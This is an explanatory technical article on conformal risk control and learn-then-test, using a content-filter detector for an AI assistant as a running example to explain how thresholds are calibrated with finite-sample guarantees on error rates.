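# Conformal risk control and learn-then-test: calibrating model error rates with finite-sample guarantees

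## What it means to calibrate an error rate

Conformal risk control and learn-then-test are statistical procedures for setting the operating threshold of a trained model. Each uses labelled examples held out from training to choose a threshold, with a mathematical guarantee that the error rate stays below a target the user chose in advance. Neither requires knowledge of how the model works. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) treats calibration as post-processing. Developers fit the model however they like, leave it unchanged, and then adjust one or a few parameters that turn its raw scores into decisions.

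Error rates need calibrating because most models output scores but most uses require decisions, so someone has to choose a threshold. People usually try several on validation data and keep one whose error rate looks acceptable. But *Risk Control*, the documentation for MAPIE, an open-source Python library for these methods, points out that a threshold that meets the target on validation data is not guaranteed to perform similarly later.

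Machine-learning researchers also use "calibration" to mean adjusting predicted probabilities until they match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the cases scored 0.3 turn out positive. Methods for this include Platt scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning, and Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) mention it as a separate line of work in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. This kind of calibration has little to do with calibrating an error rate. Squaring every score of a well-calibrated detector breaks the match with observed frequencies but keeps the cases in the same order. A threshold calibrated for its error rate would change in value and let through the same cases as before.

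### A detector and its threshold

Suppose a company runs an AI assistant, and a second model, the detector, scores each output from 0 to 1 before the user sees it. Higher scores go to outputs that look more likely to break the company's content rules. The system releases an output if its score is below 1−λ and withholds it otherwise. The adjustable number λ is the *setting*. Raising λ from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers the cutoff from 0.6 to 0.5, so a larger λ is stricter. At λ = 1 the system releases nothing, since no score is below zero. This is the *fallback setting*, λ_max, which the company uses when it cannot certify any other setting.

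To choose λ, the company draws n = 999 outputs at random from the assistant's traffic and has reviewers label each one as violating or acceptable. These labeled outputs are the *calibration set*. The *target*, α, is the highest error rate the company will accept, here 1%.

The *loss* measures the error on one example at one setting. Here it is 1 if the output breaks the rules and the system releases it, and 0 otherwise. A violating output that scores 0.55 has a loss of 1 at λ = 0.4, because the system releases it, and a loss of 0 at λ = 0.5, because the system withholds it. Tightening the setting can turn a loss of 1 into 0 but never the reverse, so the loss is *monotone*, meaning that it never rises as the setting tightens. The upper bound on the loss, written B, is 1. The *risk*, R(λ), is the expected loss over the population from which the outputs come. In this example it is the share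 of all outputs, including withheld ones, that break the rules and are released. The company cannot observe the risk, only the average loss on its 999 examples.

A guarantee covers only the error that the loss measures. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a filter for toxic comments on Wikipedia talk pages that is much like the detector here, but they bound the opposite error, false alarms. They calibrate on non-toxic comments alone, so that the filter flags at most 10% of them. With an open-source toxicity model, the filter caught 70% of the toxic comments. Missing the other 30% did not violate the guarantee, which covers only false alarms.

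The labels are informative about the next output only if the calibration outputs and the next one are *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in every order. If the 999 calibration outputs were shuffled together with the next one, no one could tell from the data which came last. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. So are 1,000 outputs that the company draws at random, without replacement, from a finite log, although these are not independent, because each draw changes what remains. Calibration outputs from March will generally not be exchangeable with an output from June if the assistant was updated in between. The condition applies only to the calibration data and the future data. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, note that the training data may come from a different distribution,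 so the company could train its detector on public or synthetic text without weakening the guarantee.

### Why a good observed rate is not enough

The naive procedure computes the observed error rate at every setting and picks the most permissive setting that meets the target. With 999 examples and a 1% target, that is the most permissive setting that releases at most nine of the labelled violations.

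Chance alone makes this unreliable. A single setting, fixed in advance, with a true risk of 1.2% would release nine or fewer violations and appear to pass in about 24% of samples of this size.

Searching over settings makes things worse, because the company judges the threshold on the same sample it used to choose it. If ten settings all had a true risk of 1.2% and their results were independent, at least one would pass about 94% of the time. Thresholds on one detector's scores are far from independent, since an output released at a strict setting is also released at every looser one. The effect is therefore much smaller for them, but it can still matter for other error measures. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025), a paper on data processing with language models, analyses the naive rule for a target on precision, the share of selected items that are correct. The rule's probability of missing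 the target increases with the number of candidate thresholds.

In the running example, the distribution of the true risk can be calculated exactly if the scores have no ties and the sample contains enough violations. The naive rule sets the cut-off at the tenth-lowest score among the violating outputs, so the nine with lower scores are released. The true risk at that cut-off depends on which 999 outputs the company drew. Angelopoulos and Bates give its distribution, a result they credit to the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk. Here it is Beta(10, 990), with a mean of exactly 1%. The true risk exceeds 1% in about 46% of calibration draws and falls between roughly 0.5% and 1.6% in 90% of them.

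Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that about 1,000 calibration points are enough for most purposes, but they have a 10% error rate in mind. At that target, the true rate typically falls between 8% and 12%, a spread of a fifth of the target either way. At a 1% target, the spread is closer to half the target, because the threshold depends mostly on where about ten violating outputs fall.

The mean is exactly 1% only because of the sample size. With 1,000 calibration outputs, the naive rule would permit ten released violations, and the average true risk would be 11/1001, or about 1.1%. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) adds a small correction for the example not yet seen, and its rule permits nine violations at both sample sizes. The naive rule's average risk therefore exceeds the 1% target only slightly. The larger problem is that a company deploys one threshold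 from one draw, and even when the average is correct, that threshold has a nearly even chance of being too loose.

### Two guarantees

Write λ̂ for the setting that a procedure selects from the calibration set. The *expectation guarantee* is

E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≤ α

where Lₙ₊₁(λ̂) is the loss on the next example at the selected setting. The average runs over the calibration draw as well as the next example. In the running example, if the company repeated the whole exercise many times, drawing 999 fresh outputs, setting the threshold and then looking at one more output, that last output would be a released violation at most 1% of the time. Conformal risk control carries this guarantee.

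The *high-probability guarantee* is

P(R(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

where the probability is over the calibration draw alone. The *failure probability*, δ, is the accepted chance that the draw leads to a setting whose risk exceeds the target. With δ = 5%, at least 95% of calibration draws give the company a setting with a true risk of 1% or less. Bates and colleagues define their method by this guarantee, and learn-then-test carries it too.

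If a thousand companies with identical assistants and detectors each draw their own calibration set and use conformal risk control, their true risks average about 1%, and about 460 of them exceed 1%. If they all use a high-probability method with δ = 5% instead, at most about 50 exceed 1%, although δ doesn't limit by how much. The high-probability guarantee is more useful to a company that calibrates once and keeps the threshold for a year, because its risk depends on a single calibration set. A company that recalibrates every week on fresh labels will have a risk over the year that is closer to the average.

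Neither guarantee implies the other at the same target. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the average guarantee fixes only the mean of the Beta distribution, and the tail determines how often a calibration draw is unlucky. Conversely, Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, shows that a high-probability guarantee on a prediction set's error rate implies an expectation guarantee at the weaker level α + δ − αδ, which is 5.95% with the running example's numbers. This level is high because it allows for the worst case, in which every output is an error whenever the draw fails. Hulsman derives a much tighter bound for ordinary thresholds.

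Some writers confuse the two. The background section of *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs* (2026) describes conformal risk control as holding the risk below α "with high probability". But the theorem Angelopoulos and colleagues prove for the method bounds an expectation and does not involve δ.

### What "distribution-free" and "finite-sample" mean

A guarantee is *finite-sample* if it holds for any number of calibration examples, not only in the limit as the number grows. It is *distribution-free* if it holds for every possible distribution of inputs and labels. Both guarantees above are finite-sample and distribution-free. Hulsman contrasts them with the usual guarantees for complex models, which hold only for very large datasets or under strong assumptions about how the data arose.

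A "distribution-free" guarantee holds for any data distribution, but it still assumes that the calibration data and future data share that distribution. Conformal risk control requires exchangeable examples, and the high-probability methods, in their standard form, require independent draws from one distribution.

A finite-sample guarantee holds at any sample size, but a small sample may be too small for the guarantee to be useful. With 50 labelled outputs and a 1% target, conformal risk control cannot certify any setting, so it returns the fallback, which meets the target only because the assistant never answers.

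With a bad detector, meeting the target can also mean withholding most outputs. Suppose 5% of the assistant's outputs are violations and the detector's scores are random noise. Reducing released violations to 1% of traffic then requires withholding about four in five outputs, good and bad alike. Angelopoulos and Bates note that conformal guarantees hold for any score function, but the usefulness of the result depends almost entirely on how well the scores rank the cases. Some targets can't be met at any setting, in which case learn-then-test certifies none.

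Both guarantees are also *marginal*, meaning they limit the error rate averaged over the whole population of inputs. A rate that averages 1% can still be much higher for one group or user.

### Where the methods come from

The distinction between the two guarantees is older than machine learning. In the 1940s, statisticians worked on tolerance regions, which are ranges that contain a stated share of a population with a stated probability, such as 90% of future measurements with probability 99%. Hulsman traces the idea to Samuel Wilks in 1941 and says that Abraham Wald extended it to several variables in 1943 and John Tukey to regions of general shape in 1947. In an early report for the US National Bureau of Standards, Proschan distinguished intervals that contain a given proportion of the population on average from intervals that contain at least that proportion a stated share of the time.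 The same distinction appears in work on classifiers. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (2015) studies classifiers that must keep one type of error under a cap. To hold the cap with high probability, it replaces the usual empirical quantile of the scores with a different position in the sorted list.

According to Angelopoulos and Bates's history, Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed conformal prediction between 1996 and 1999. It turns a model's single answer into a set of answers that contains the true one with, say, 90% probability. The original version refits the model many times. In 2002 Vovk, with Harris Papadopoulos and Kostas Proedrou, introduced the version that risk control builds on, which fits the model once and sets the threshold on separate data.

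Conformal prediction controls a loss that is 1 if the set misses the true answer and 0 if it contains it. In 2021, Bates and colleagues extended this to any monotone loss, with a high-probability guarantee. Their motivating example is a brain scan, where leaving out a stroke might carry a loss of 100 and leaving out a normal result a loss of 0.1. Learn-then-test appeared as a preprint the same year and was published as *Learn Then Test* in the *Annals of Applied Statistics* in 2025. It treats each candidate setting as a hypothesis to test, so the loss need not be monotone. Conformal risk control, a 2022 preprint published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, returned to conformal prediction's guarantee in expectation and extended it from missed answers to any bounded monotone loss. Hulsman shows that for the original 0-or-1 loss, it gives the same sets as the 2002 version of conformal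 prediction.

Theorists have most recently been working on the monotone condition. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) addresses it directly, and *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (2026) describes the new approach as relying on stability, which is roughly how little the result changes when one example changes. The three established methods, all available in MAPIE, compare as follows.

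| Method | Guarantee | Loss | Assumption about the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-controlling prediction sets (2021) | High-probability | Monotone | Independent draws from one distribution |
| Learn-then-test (2021) | High-probability | Monotone or not | Independent draws from one distribution |
| Conformal risk control (2022) | Expectation | Monotone and bounded | Exchangeable examples |

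## Choosing the loss and the target

Calibration starts with defining the loss, because the guarantee covers only that loss. The company first has to decide whether one data point is a single output, as in the running example, or a user's whole history, which calls for different methods.

### Three error rates for one filter

Suppose the assistant produces 10,000 outputs and 500 of them break the rules. The filter releases 9,000 outputs, including 50 of the 500 violations. The company could accurately report any of three error rates.

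| Rate | Calculation | Claim it supports | Monotone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 of 10,000 outputs | One output in 200 is a violation that gets through | Yes |
| 0.56% | 50 of 9,000 released outputs | One in 180 of the outputs users see is a violation | No |
| 10% | 50 of 500 violations | The filter misses one violation in ten | Yes |

The running example uses the rate over all outputs, which measures how much harm gets through per unit of traffic. When violations are rare, this rate is low even if the filter catches few of them. For example, an assistant that breaks the rules in 0.8% of its outputs meets a 1% target with no filter.

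The miss rate describes the filter itself, but the company must calibrate it using only violating outputs. If 5% of outputs are violations, a calibration set of 999 contains only about 50 usable examples.

The rate among released outputs, called the *selective error rate*, matters most to someone reading an answer. It is not monotone because its denominator changes with the setting. Suppose the company tightens the filter and withholds another 1,000 outputs, two of which are violations. The filter now releases 8,000 outputs, including 48 violations. The rate over all outputs falls to 0.48% and the miss rate to 9.6%, but the selective error rate rises to 0.6%. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) treats marginal and selective risk as separate targets, with a different procedure for each.

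### Partial and weighted losses

A yes/no loss counts every violation equally, but when errors can be partial, the loss can be the fraction missed. Angelopoulos and colleagues apply this to images of gut polyps, where the loss is the share of polyp pixels the model misses. They calibrated on 1,000 images with a 10% target, and the loss averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data. Because every image counts equally, a model could meet this target by missing a tenth of each polyp or by missing one polyp in ten entirely and outlining the rest perfectly, and the difference would matter to a doctor.

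Other errors differ in severity, and the loss can weight them accordingly. In a brain-scan example from Bates and colleagues, the model returns a list of possible diagnoses. The loss is 100 if the list wrongly omits stroke and 0.1 if it wrongly omits a normal result. The target α limits the average loss per scan, so α = 1 allows one missed stroke per 100 scans if there are no other errors.

The weights can also be used to build the list. Bates and colleagues rank each diagnosis by its probability times its loss. A stroke with a 2% probability scores 2 and a normal result with a 90% probability scores 0.09, so the stroke goes on the list first. They prove that if the probabilities are exact, this rule gives the shortest lists on average for a given risk. Calibration does not check whether the weights are sensible, though. In their experiment on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000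 categories, Bates and colleagues drew the weights at random between 0 and 1, so the experiment tests the mathematics but not how well people choose weights.

### The bound on the loss

Conformal risk control treats the next example as if it had the largest possible loss, B. With n calibration examples, this adds B/(n+1) to the estimated risk. In the running example, this term is 1/1000, a tenth of the 1% target.

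Suppose the company scores the worst violations at 100 and the mild ones at 1, but leaves the target at 0.01. The addition becomes 0.1, ten times the target, so no setting can pass even if every calibration loss is zero. The company would need at least 9,999 examples. This minimum depends on the ratio of B to α, so dividing every loss by 100 would not lower it, because the target would have to be divided by 100 too.

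The largest loss in the sample is not a safe choice for B, because a sample can miss rare, large losses. Suppose that one output in 10,000 causes a loss of 10,000, and every other loss is 0 or 1. The rare outputs add 1 to the expected loss, but about 90% of samples of 999 contain none of them, so the largest observed loss in those samples is at most 1. Bates and colleagues show more generally that if a non-negative loss has no upper limit, no method can give a useful finite-sample bound on its mean without further assumptions.

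One such assumption limits the ratio of the loss's standard deviation to its mean. This is hard to check because the rare losses that matter most are probably missing from the sample. The company could instead cap the loss at a chosen B, but the guarantee would then cover only the capped loss.

The bound can differ between settings. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) notes that the largest possible loss may be much smaller at strict settings, and describes a 2025 refinement that uses a known bound for each λ. For example, if an assistant could issue refunds and stricter settings lowered the maximum refund, the maximum at each setting would be the bound for that λ.

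### When an average hides rare harm

Two hypothetical assistants each produce 1,000 outputs, with losses scored from 0 to 100. Assistant A makes 100 minor errors with a loss of 1 each, and Assistant B makes one error with a loss of 100.

| | Mean loss | 95th percentile | Mean of worst 5% | Mean of worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Assistant B | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 10 |

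The two have the same mean loss. The 95th percentile is the smallest value with at least 95% of the losses at or below it. It is a *quantile*, known in finance as value-at-risk (VaR). B has the lower 95th percentile, because more than 95% of its outputs are harmless. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, criticise quantiles for not reflecting how bad the more extreme losses are.

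The mean of the worst share of losses, called conditional value-at-risk or *CVaR*, does take them into account. If F⁻¹(p) is the p-th quantile of the loss and 1−β is the share to average over, then

CVaR_β = (1/(1−β)) ∫ F⁻¹(p) dp, with p running from β to 1.

The choice of share matters because B looks twice as bad as A over the worst 5% but ten times as bad over the worst 1%.

Tail measures such as CVaR are useful only when losses vary in size, so they add nothing for a yes/no loss. If 1% of outputs are released violations, the worst 5% consists of those and four times as many harmless outputs, so the mean loss in that 5% is 20%. Limiting that mean to 20% is the same as limiting the ordinary rate to 1%.

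### Controlling the tail

Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, bound the whole distribution of losses. They use the sorted calibration losses to compute an upper bound on every quantile, and with probability at least 1−δ all of these bounds hold together. The mean, VaR or CVaR calculated from them is then an upper bound on the true value. A company can therefore change its tail measure afterwards, for instance if an auditor asks for a different one.

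This flexibility makes the bounds looser. On a task of labelling objects in photographs, with δ = 5%, one of their curves guaranteed a mean loss of at most 0.088. A method designed only for means guaranteed at most 0.055, and the actual mean was 0.048. Their best bound on CVaR was 0.419, about twice the actual 0.207.

Chen and colleagues get tighter bounds by estimating the chosen tail measure directly and adding a margin based on the normal distribution. They generated 40 responses to each of 10,000 prompts with Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta, and filtered them for quality and variety. They kept only the responses that a toxicity model scored below a threshold. The loss was the worst toxicity rating among the responses kept, with a second toxicity model standing in for human raters. They calibrated on 60% of the prompts, and tail risk on the rest met the target. However, their theorem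 holds only as the calibration set grows without limit, although they promise finite-sample guarantees in the introduction.

Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) found in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* that the difference matters with small samples. They tested methods on outlining polyps, labelling photographs and recognising emotions in text, using 200 calibration and 500 test examples and repeating each experiment 1,000 times. The loss was the share of correct pixels or labels missed, and the target was to keep the mean of the worst 20% of losses at or below 0.4 with 90% confidence. The method of Chen and colleagues met this target in only about 84% of trials. Two bounds of the kind Snell and colleagues use met it every time, but they were far stricter than necessary, with tail losses of only 0.03 to 0.08.

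Shi and colleagues propose a method that calculates how a batch of future losses could fall into the gaps between the sorted calibration losses, and counts each future loss as the upper end of its gap. The method succeeded in 92.5% to 96% of trials, and for photographs it shortened the average list from 6.8 labels to 3.3. Its guarantee covers the tail of the losses in a future batch of fixed size, here 500 examples, rather than in the whole population.

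*Spectral risk* generalises CVaR. It is a weighted average of all the quantiles of the loss, with worse losses getting at least as much weight as milder ones. For example, some experiments in *Spectral Conformal Risk Control* (Esfeh, Yan and colleagues, 2026) put 95% of the weight on the ordinary mean and 5% on the mean of the worst tenth of losses. The paper's proofs assume an idealised sampling step that its software only approximates.

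Tail control can make prediction sets much larger. The supplement to *Spectral Conformal Risk Control* reports tests on ImageNet with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Ordinary conformal prediction listed 4.8 labels per image on average, and controlling the mean of the worst tenth of losses raised this to 101. Much of the increase comes from using a yes/no loss, because keeping the mean of the worst tenth to 10% then requires an overall error rate of at most 1%.

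The extra weight on bad losses also applies to the bound B. *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* (Eom and Ersal, 2026) weights each loss by its rank to plan safe paths for vehicles. For the mean of the worst 5% of losses, the largest weight is 20, so with 999 examples and B = 1, the allowance for the next example rises from 0.1% to about 2%, which puts a 1% target out of reach. The weights also depend on the true loss distribution, which Eom and Ersal have to estimate from separate data, so their proof does not strictly cover the version they run.

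All of these methods adjust a model after training. *Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) instead includes the calibration step in training, and reports better average performance than calibrating afterwards.

### Setting α and δ

The target should reflect how much harm the company can accept. One way to set it is to divide the number of released violations the company can accept each day by the number of daily outputs. With a million outputs a day, a 1% target allows an average of 10,000 released violations. If the company can accept only 100, the target is 0.01%, and conformal risk control needs at least 9,999 labelled outputs to certify any setting other than the fallback.

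Another way to choose the target is by cost. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs* recommends a target for the selective error rate equal to the cost of withholding an output divided by the cost of an error. If withholding costs $1 and a released violation costs $100, the target is 1%. At that rate, each released output costs $1 on average, the same as withholding it, so the company would do equally well to release nothing. The target is therefore a ceiling, and running the assistant saves money only if the rate is lower.

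Strict targets also need more labels. To get an upper bound within 10% of the true risk, Bates and colleagues suggest, as a rough guide, about 1,000 calibration examples for a 10% target, a few thousand for 1% and about 10,000 for 0.1%. These numbers are optimistic for yes/no losses. At an error rate of 0.1%, 10,000 outputs contain about ten errors, and with δ = 10% the exact upper bound is about 50% above the observed rate.

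Bates and colleagues call 10% a representative value for δ. Lowering δ makes the calibration more conservative, but much less so than lowering α. In the simplest bound they discuss, the safety margin is proportional to the square root of log(1/δ), so cutting δ from 5% to 0.5% widens it by only about a third. A company that calibrates many products has good reason to choose a small δ, because each calibration has its own chance of failing.

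### The cost of the fallback

Chen and colleagues note that a system can meet any target by never answering. In the example of 10,000 outputs, the fallback setting would withhold all 9,500 acceptable ones. The filter described earlier withholds 450 violations and 550 acceptable outputs, so it blocks 5.8% of the acceptable ones. Readers need a figure like this to tell whether a low error rate comes from a good detector or from a system that refuses nearly everything.

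Methods that return lists of labels can fail in the same way. In another ImageNet test in the supplement to *Spectral Conformal Risk Control*, with a 1% target and 1,000 calibration images, the spectral method met the target, but its lists were useless because they contained on average at least 999 of the 1,000 possible labels. Conformal risk control, which has a weaker guarantee that holds only in expectation, averaged 84 labels per list at the same target.

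Some newer methods therefore include usefulness in the requirement. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) sets both a maximum risk and a minimum answering rate. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) assigns a value to each answer and a penalty to each abstention, and considers the total together with the risk.

Withholding an output can also do harm. The conformal risk control theorem requires the loss at the strictest setting to be at most α on every example. The company satisfies this by scoring every withheld output as 0, but an assistant that withholds an answer about a drug overdose could injure someone. If the loss includes that injury, releasing nothing may no longer meet the target. Tightening the setting can also increase the loss, so the loss is no longer monotone.

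## Controlling the expected loss: conformal risk control

Once the company has fixed a loss, its upper bound B and a target α, conformal risk control needs one calculation to choose the setting. At each λ, the company adds up the losses on the n calibration examples, adds B for the example it has not yet seen, and divides by n + 1. It then takes the most permissive setting at which the result is no more than α:

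λ̂ = the smallest λ for which (L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

If no setting passes, the procedure returns the fallback, λ_max. Angelopoulos and colleagues also write the rule as requiring the ordinary calibration average to be at most α − (B − α)/n. The procedure is therefore the naive rule with a slightly lower target, and the reduction shrinks as n grows.

In the running example, B is 1 and n + 1 is 1,000. A setting that releases k labelled violations passes when (k + 1)/1000 is at most 1%, so k can be at most nine. The cut-off is therefore the tenth-lowest score among the violating outputs, the same as under the naive rule at this sample size. If that score is 0.37, then λ̂ = 0.63, and the system releases everything that scores below 0.37, including nine labelled violations. When losses can be fractions, sorting the scores is not enough to find the threshold, but the total loss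 still falls as λ rises, so a binary search finds it quickly.

The company may also want released severe violations to make up at most 0.1% of all outputs. It then calculates a threshold for each target and deploys the stricter one. Both guarantees hold, because a stricter threshold cannot raise either loss. With 999 labelled outputs, meeting the second target requires a threshold that releases none of the severe violations among them.

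The guarantee requires exchangeable examples, a monotone loss that never exceeds B, and a loss of at most α on every example at the fallback setting. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without monotonicity, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B. The loss must also be right-continuous, a technical condition that concerns ties at the cut-off. The detector meets this condition because the system withholds any output whose score equals the cut-off. If the system released such outputs, a cut-off of 0.37 would release the tenth violation as well.

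### The smallest usable sample

Because the rule always adds B, a setting can pass only if B/(n + 1) is at most α. *ReCIRC* (2026), which builds on the same rule, writes this condition as n ≥ B/α − 1. A yes/no loss with a 1% target therefore needs at least 99 examples.

A sample of 99 is enough for the guarantee, but the resulting threshold is fragile. At that size, the rule permits no released violations in the sample, so the lowest-scoring violation sets the cut-off, and one unusual example can determine how much the assistant answers. A company that calibrates separately for several groups of users needs at least 99 examples in each group.

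The permitted number of released violations rises by one for every 100 labels. It is zero from 99 to 198 labels, one from 199 to 298, and nine from 999 to 1,098. With 1,098 labels, the average true risk is therefore 10/1,099, or 0.91%, and the company withholds somewhat more outputs than its target requires. For a yes/no loss, the procedure avoids this excess only when (n + 1)α is a whole number, which is why the running example has 999 outputs and not 1,000.

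### Why the guarantee holds

Suppose the company could also see the label of the next output. It would then have n + 1 losses and could find λ*, the smallest setting at which their plain average is at most α. In the running example, λ* permits ten released violations among 1,000 outputs. The company cannot compute λ*, but Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the guarantee by comparing λ̂ with λ*.

1. The next example's loss is at most B. At any setting that passes the rule, the total of all n + 1 losses is therefore at most the calibration total plus B, which is at most (n + 1)α.
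2. So λ̂ meets the condition that defines λ*. Since λ* is the smallest setting that does, λ̂ is at least as strict as λ*. If no setting passes and the procedure returns λ_max, this is still true, because no setting is stricter than λ_max.
3. The loss is monotone, so the next example's loss at λ̂ is at most its loss at λ*.
4. Shuffling the n + 1 examples does not change λ*. By exchangeability, each of them is equally likely to be the one that came last. The expected loss of the last example at λ*, given the whole collection, is therefore the plain average at λ*, which is at most α.

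Averaging over all the collections that could have arisen gives E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≤ α.

The exchangeability argument needs λ* because λ̂ does not treat the n + 1 examples alike. The company chose λ̂ by looking at the first n examples but not the last. In the running example, if the scores have no ties and the sample contains enough violations, the rule always releases exactly nine violations among the 999 calibration outputs, or 0.90%. The next output is a released violation with probability 1.00%. The calibration rate is slightly lower because the threshold was fitted to those examples. With 99 examples the gap is larger, since the calibration rate is always zero and the rate for the next output is still 1%.

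*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* presents the same proof by leaving out one example at a time. With 1,000 outputs, we hold out each one in turn, calibrate on the other 999, and check whether the held-out output is a violation that the system would release. If it is one of the ten lowest-scoring violations, the cut-off moves up from the tenth to the eleventh, and the system releases it. Otherwise the cut-off stays at the tenth, and the system does not release a held-out violation, because it scores above the cut-off. The system therefore releases a held-out violation in exactly ten of the 1,000 cases, which is the 1% target.

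Of the two main assumptions, exchangeability makes the average loss over the rounds equal to the expected loss on a real future output, and monotonicity keeps that average at or below α.

### Conformal prediction as a special case

Split conformal prediction, the 2002 version that fits the model once, starts from a score s(x, y) that is high when the answer y looks wrong for the input x. The prediction set for a new input contains every answer with a score of at most λ. The loss is 0 if the set contains the true answer and 1 if it misses it, which happens when the true answer's score is above λ.

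Conformal risk control then sets λ̂ to the smallest λ at which the number of calibration scores above λ, plus one, is at most α(n + 1). Equivalently, at least (1 − α)(n + 1) calibration scores must be at or below λ. So λ̂ is the kth-smallest calibration score, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up, which is the usual conformal threshold. With 99 examples and a 10% target, λ̂ is the 90th-smallest score.

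The running example fits this pattern too. Each violating output gets the number 1 minus its detector score, and each acceptable output gets a number lower than that of any violating output. The 990th-smallest of the 999 numbers is λ̂, and the nine larger numbers belong to the violations that the system releases.

### How close the average comes to the target

A rule that released nothing would also meet the target, so it matters that conformal risk control does not fall far below it. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, under further conditions,

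E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≥ α − 2B/(n + 1).

In the running example, this puts the average risk between 0.8% and 1%. One B/(n + 1) in the gap comes from assigning the unseen example the largest possible loss. The other arises because the average loss can drop by up to B/(n + 1) at once as λ changes, so the best available setting may undershoot the target by that much. Angelopoulos and colleagues also construct losses for which the gap is arbitrarily close to 2B/(n + 1), so no better bound holds for all monotone losses. For yes/no losses, the gap is at most 1/(n + 1).

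The lower bound requires more assumptions than the guarantee. The examples must be independent draws, the losses must be nonnegative, and the probability that an example's loss jumps at any particular λ must be zero. The last condition rules out detectors with coarse scores. If a detector gives only scores of 0.1, 0.2 and so on, many violations share each score, and any threshold catches or misses all of them together.

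The published theorem also omits a condition. A model whose loss is zero at every setting meets every requirement that Angelopoulos and colleagues list, yet its expected loss is not close to α. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) includes the missing condition in its own version of the bound, requiring the average loss at the loosest setting to be at least about α. An assistant that breaks the rules in only 0.3% of its outputs has a risk of 0.3% with the filter off, and no calibration method can or should raise it to 1%.

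Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, each with 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test examples.

| Task | Loss | n | Target | Mean risk | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining polyps | Share of polyp pixels missed | 1,000 | 10% | 9.87% | 1.14 |
| Listing objects in photographs (MS COCO) | Share of true labels missed | 4,000 | 10% | 9.96% | 0.52 |
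| Classifying photographs (ImageNet) | Distance from the true class in a tree of categories | 30,000 | 5% | 4.99% | 0.11 |
| Answering questions (Natural Questions) | 1 minus the best word overlap with a correct answer | 2,500 | 30% | 29.96% | 1.50 |

All four means fall between the lower bound and the target, to within rounding. For polyps, that range is 9.80% to 10%.

The standard deviations are harder to interpret because they include noise from the test sets. The polyp risk in each split is an average over 781 test images, and the MS COCO risk is an average over 1,000. Hulsman works out the effect of this noise for yes/no losses. In that case the measured error count follows a Beta-Binomial distribution, which is wider than the Beta distribution of the true risk. A rough calculation from the sample sizes suggests that test noise accounts for a little over half of the variance for polyps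 and about four fifths for MS COCO. The true risk would then have a standard deviation of roughly 0.75 points for polyps and 0.23 for MS COCO.

### What the average hides

The guarantee limits only the average risk over random draws of the calibration set, so a polyp model calibrated to a target risk of 10% can easily have a true risk of 10.7%.

For yes/no losses without ties, the true risk follows a Beta distribution. If each calibration output is used as a cut-off and replaced by the true risk it would produce, the results behave like n random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With n = 999, the procedure picks the tenth-smallest, which follows the Beta(10, 990) distribution and has a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the general variance as α(1 − α)/(n + 2) and states the result for independent draws, a stronger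 condition than exchangeability.

The table applies this distribution to a 1% target at three sample sizes.

| Calibration outputs | Violations the rule may release | Standard deviation of true risk (points) | Draws with true risk above 1% | Draws with true risk above 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | 0.99 | 37% | 22% |
| 999 | 9 | 0.31 | 46% | 7% |
| 9,999 | 99 | 0.10 | 49% | Under 0.01% |

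More labels make large overshoots rare, but the share of draws above the target rises towards one half, because the distribution tightens around the target and becomes more symmetrical. A company that wants to be under 1%, not just near it, has to do something other than collect more data, such as calibrate to a lower target.

Each future output, taken alone, has at most a 1% chance of being a released violation, but all outputs pass through the same threshold. If an unlucky calibration draw makes that threshold too loose, it is too loose for every output. Over a million outputs, one draw might lead to 5,000 released violations and another to 16,000, and the company will not know which kind of draw it had. Checking 1,000 fresh outputs would help only a little, because the measured rate has a standard deviation of 0.44 percentage points across calibration draws, which is wider than the spread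 of the true risk.

Real data show the same pattern. In *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, Snell and Griffiths (2025) ran conformal risk control on 10,000 random splits of MS COCO, each with 1,000 calibration and 3,952 test images. The measured risk exceeded the target in 43.76% of the splits. In a small synthetic test with ten calibration examples and a 40% target, it exceeded the target in 20.92% of trials. This figure is lower because the correction for the unseen example is large with only ten calibration examples, and it brought the average risk down to about 34%.

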